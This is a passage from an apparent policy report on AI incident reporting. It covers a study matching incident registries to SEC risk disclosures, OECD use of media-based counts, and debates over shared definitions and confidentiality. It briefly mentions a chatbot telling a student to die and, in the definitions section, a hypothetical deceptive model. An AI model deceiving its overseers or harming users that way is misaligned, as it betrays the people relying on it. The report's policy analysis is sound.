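Researchers can answer some policy questions by linking registries to another public record, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings must disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

The researchers compared their merged collection of 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Of these incidents, 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 had suitable filings from both before and after the incident. The two sources shared no identifier, so the researchers matched them by company name and type of risk.

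| | Risk disclosed before the incident | Risk not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed at the next filing** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed at the next filing** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second.

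A comparison of broad and narrow categories showed that companies rarely disclosed harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Of the 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk the company had not already disclosed, only 99 led to disclosure in its next filing. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

Companies that list many risks will match more incidents by chance. To test for this, the researchers randomly swapped risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, and repeated this 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 29 per cent of these social harms in advance, but they actually disclosed 1 per cent, so chance can't explain why they disclosed so few. For system failures, they would have disclosed 54 per cent by chance and actually disclosed 62 per cent.

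Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue, but harm to a whole country's news media is harder for any one person to sue over. The study can't confirm this explanation because it measured disclosures, not costs. The researchers don't treat missing disclosures as violations of the law.

One proposed remedy is to require companies to disclose important effects on people as well as on investors. Another is for public authorities to use fines to make harms to people expensive enough to matter to investors.

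The study has a large gap because three quarters of the merged incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, for example, isn't registered but is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The results may also differ for smaller companies and those outside the English-speaking world, which get less news coverage.

Merging the registries took considerable work, but the researchers could do it and make the comparison because the registries and filings are public. Nobody outside the authorities could make the same comparison with the EU's serious incident reports.

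### How official bodies use registries

The OECD's 2026 report on AI incident trends, for example, relies on registry counts from AIM. The report's title limits the findings to incidents and hazards "reported by the media", and the OECD warns that it doesn't verify what the articles report. The counts can therefore show which problems journalists are covering, but not which are doing the most harm.

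European regulators have used the OECD's work more as a model for their own reports than as a source of numbers. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) states an aim of aligning with the OECD's framework, but the guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, so this aim applies to only one of the EU's two reporting duties.

Governments could also use registry counts as a minimum, as the officials in the consultations suggested. Mengesha and colleagues think this is reasonable for most harms, even if a registry contains some duplicates, because so many incidents go unreported. Their chatbot example supports this, since even the highest registry count was a small fraction of the estimated number of harmful conversations. Using counts this way is riskier for harms that journalists nearly always cover, such as deaths in self-driving cars, because a few duplicate entries could push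 the count above the true number.

### Whether definitions or confidentiality matter more

Sidhu and colleagues see conflicting legal definitions as a source of friction, while Mengesha and colleagues emphasize more the laws' narrow scope and the lack of any requirement to combine or publish reports.

Two cases suggest that shared definitions do not by themselves create a common set of data. The EU's two reporting duties use the same definition of a serious incident, but they have different recipients, deadlines and templates. New York has adopted California's definition, but companies will still report to each state separately, and neither law requires the reports to be published.

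Pooling regulators' reports would be useful even if the definitions still differed. Analysts would need access to the reports, but they could then label each one by whether harm occurred and compare only the categories that the laws share.

Definitions matter more for events that a law leaves out. European regulators would not receive reports of a deceptive model that has harmed nobody unless they were given California's reports or the EU widened its own definition. Several of the limits that Mengesha and colleagues describe also result partly from narrow definitions. Adopting the same narrow definition everywhere would make the reports consistent but no more complete.

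Unlike researchers, companies may have only a day or two after a serious failure to decide which laws apply. Different definitions make that decision harder and mistakes more likely. A common definition would help companies even if every report stayed confidential.

Confidentiality may also make companies more open, because their reports won't immediately appear in the news or in a lawsuit. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. However, Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which supports publishing some information, though not necessarily the full reports.

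Regulators could publish a short record of each incident, with an identifier, the date, the country, the type of harm and, where possible, the product. They could delay publication during an investigation and leave out security details and trade secrets. Registries could then match official reports with news coverage and see which kinds of harm journalists miss. Regulators wouldn't have to agree on a single definition of an incident, as long as they recorded which law had required each report.
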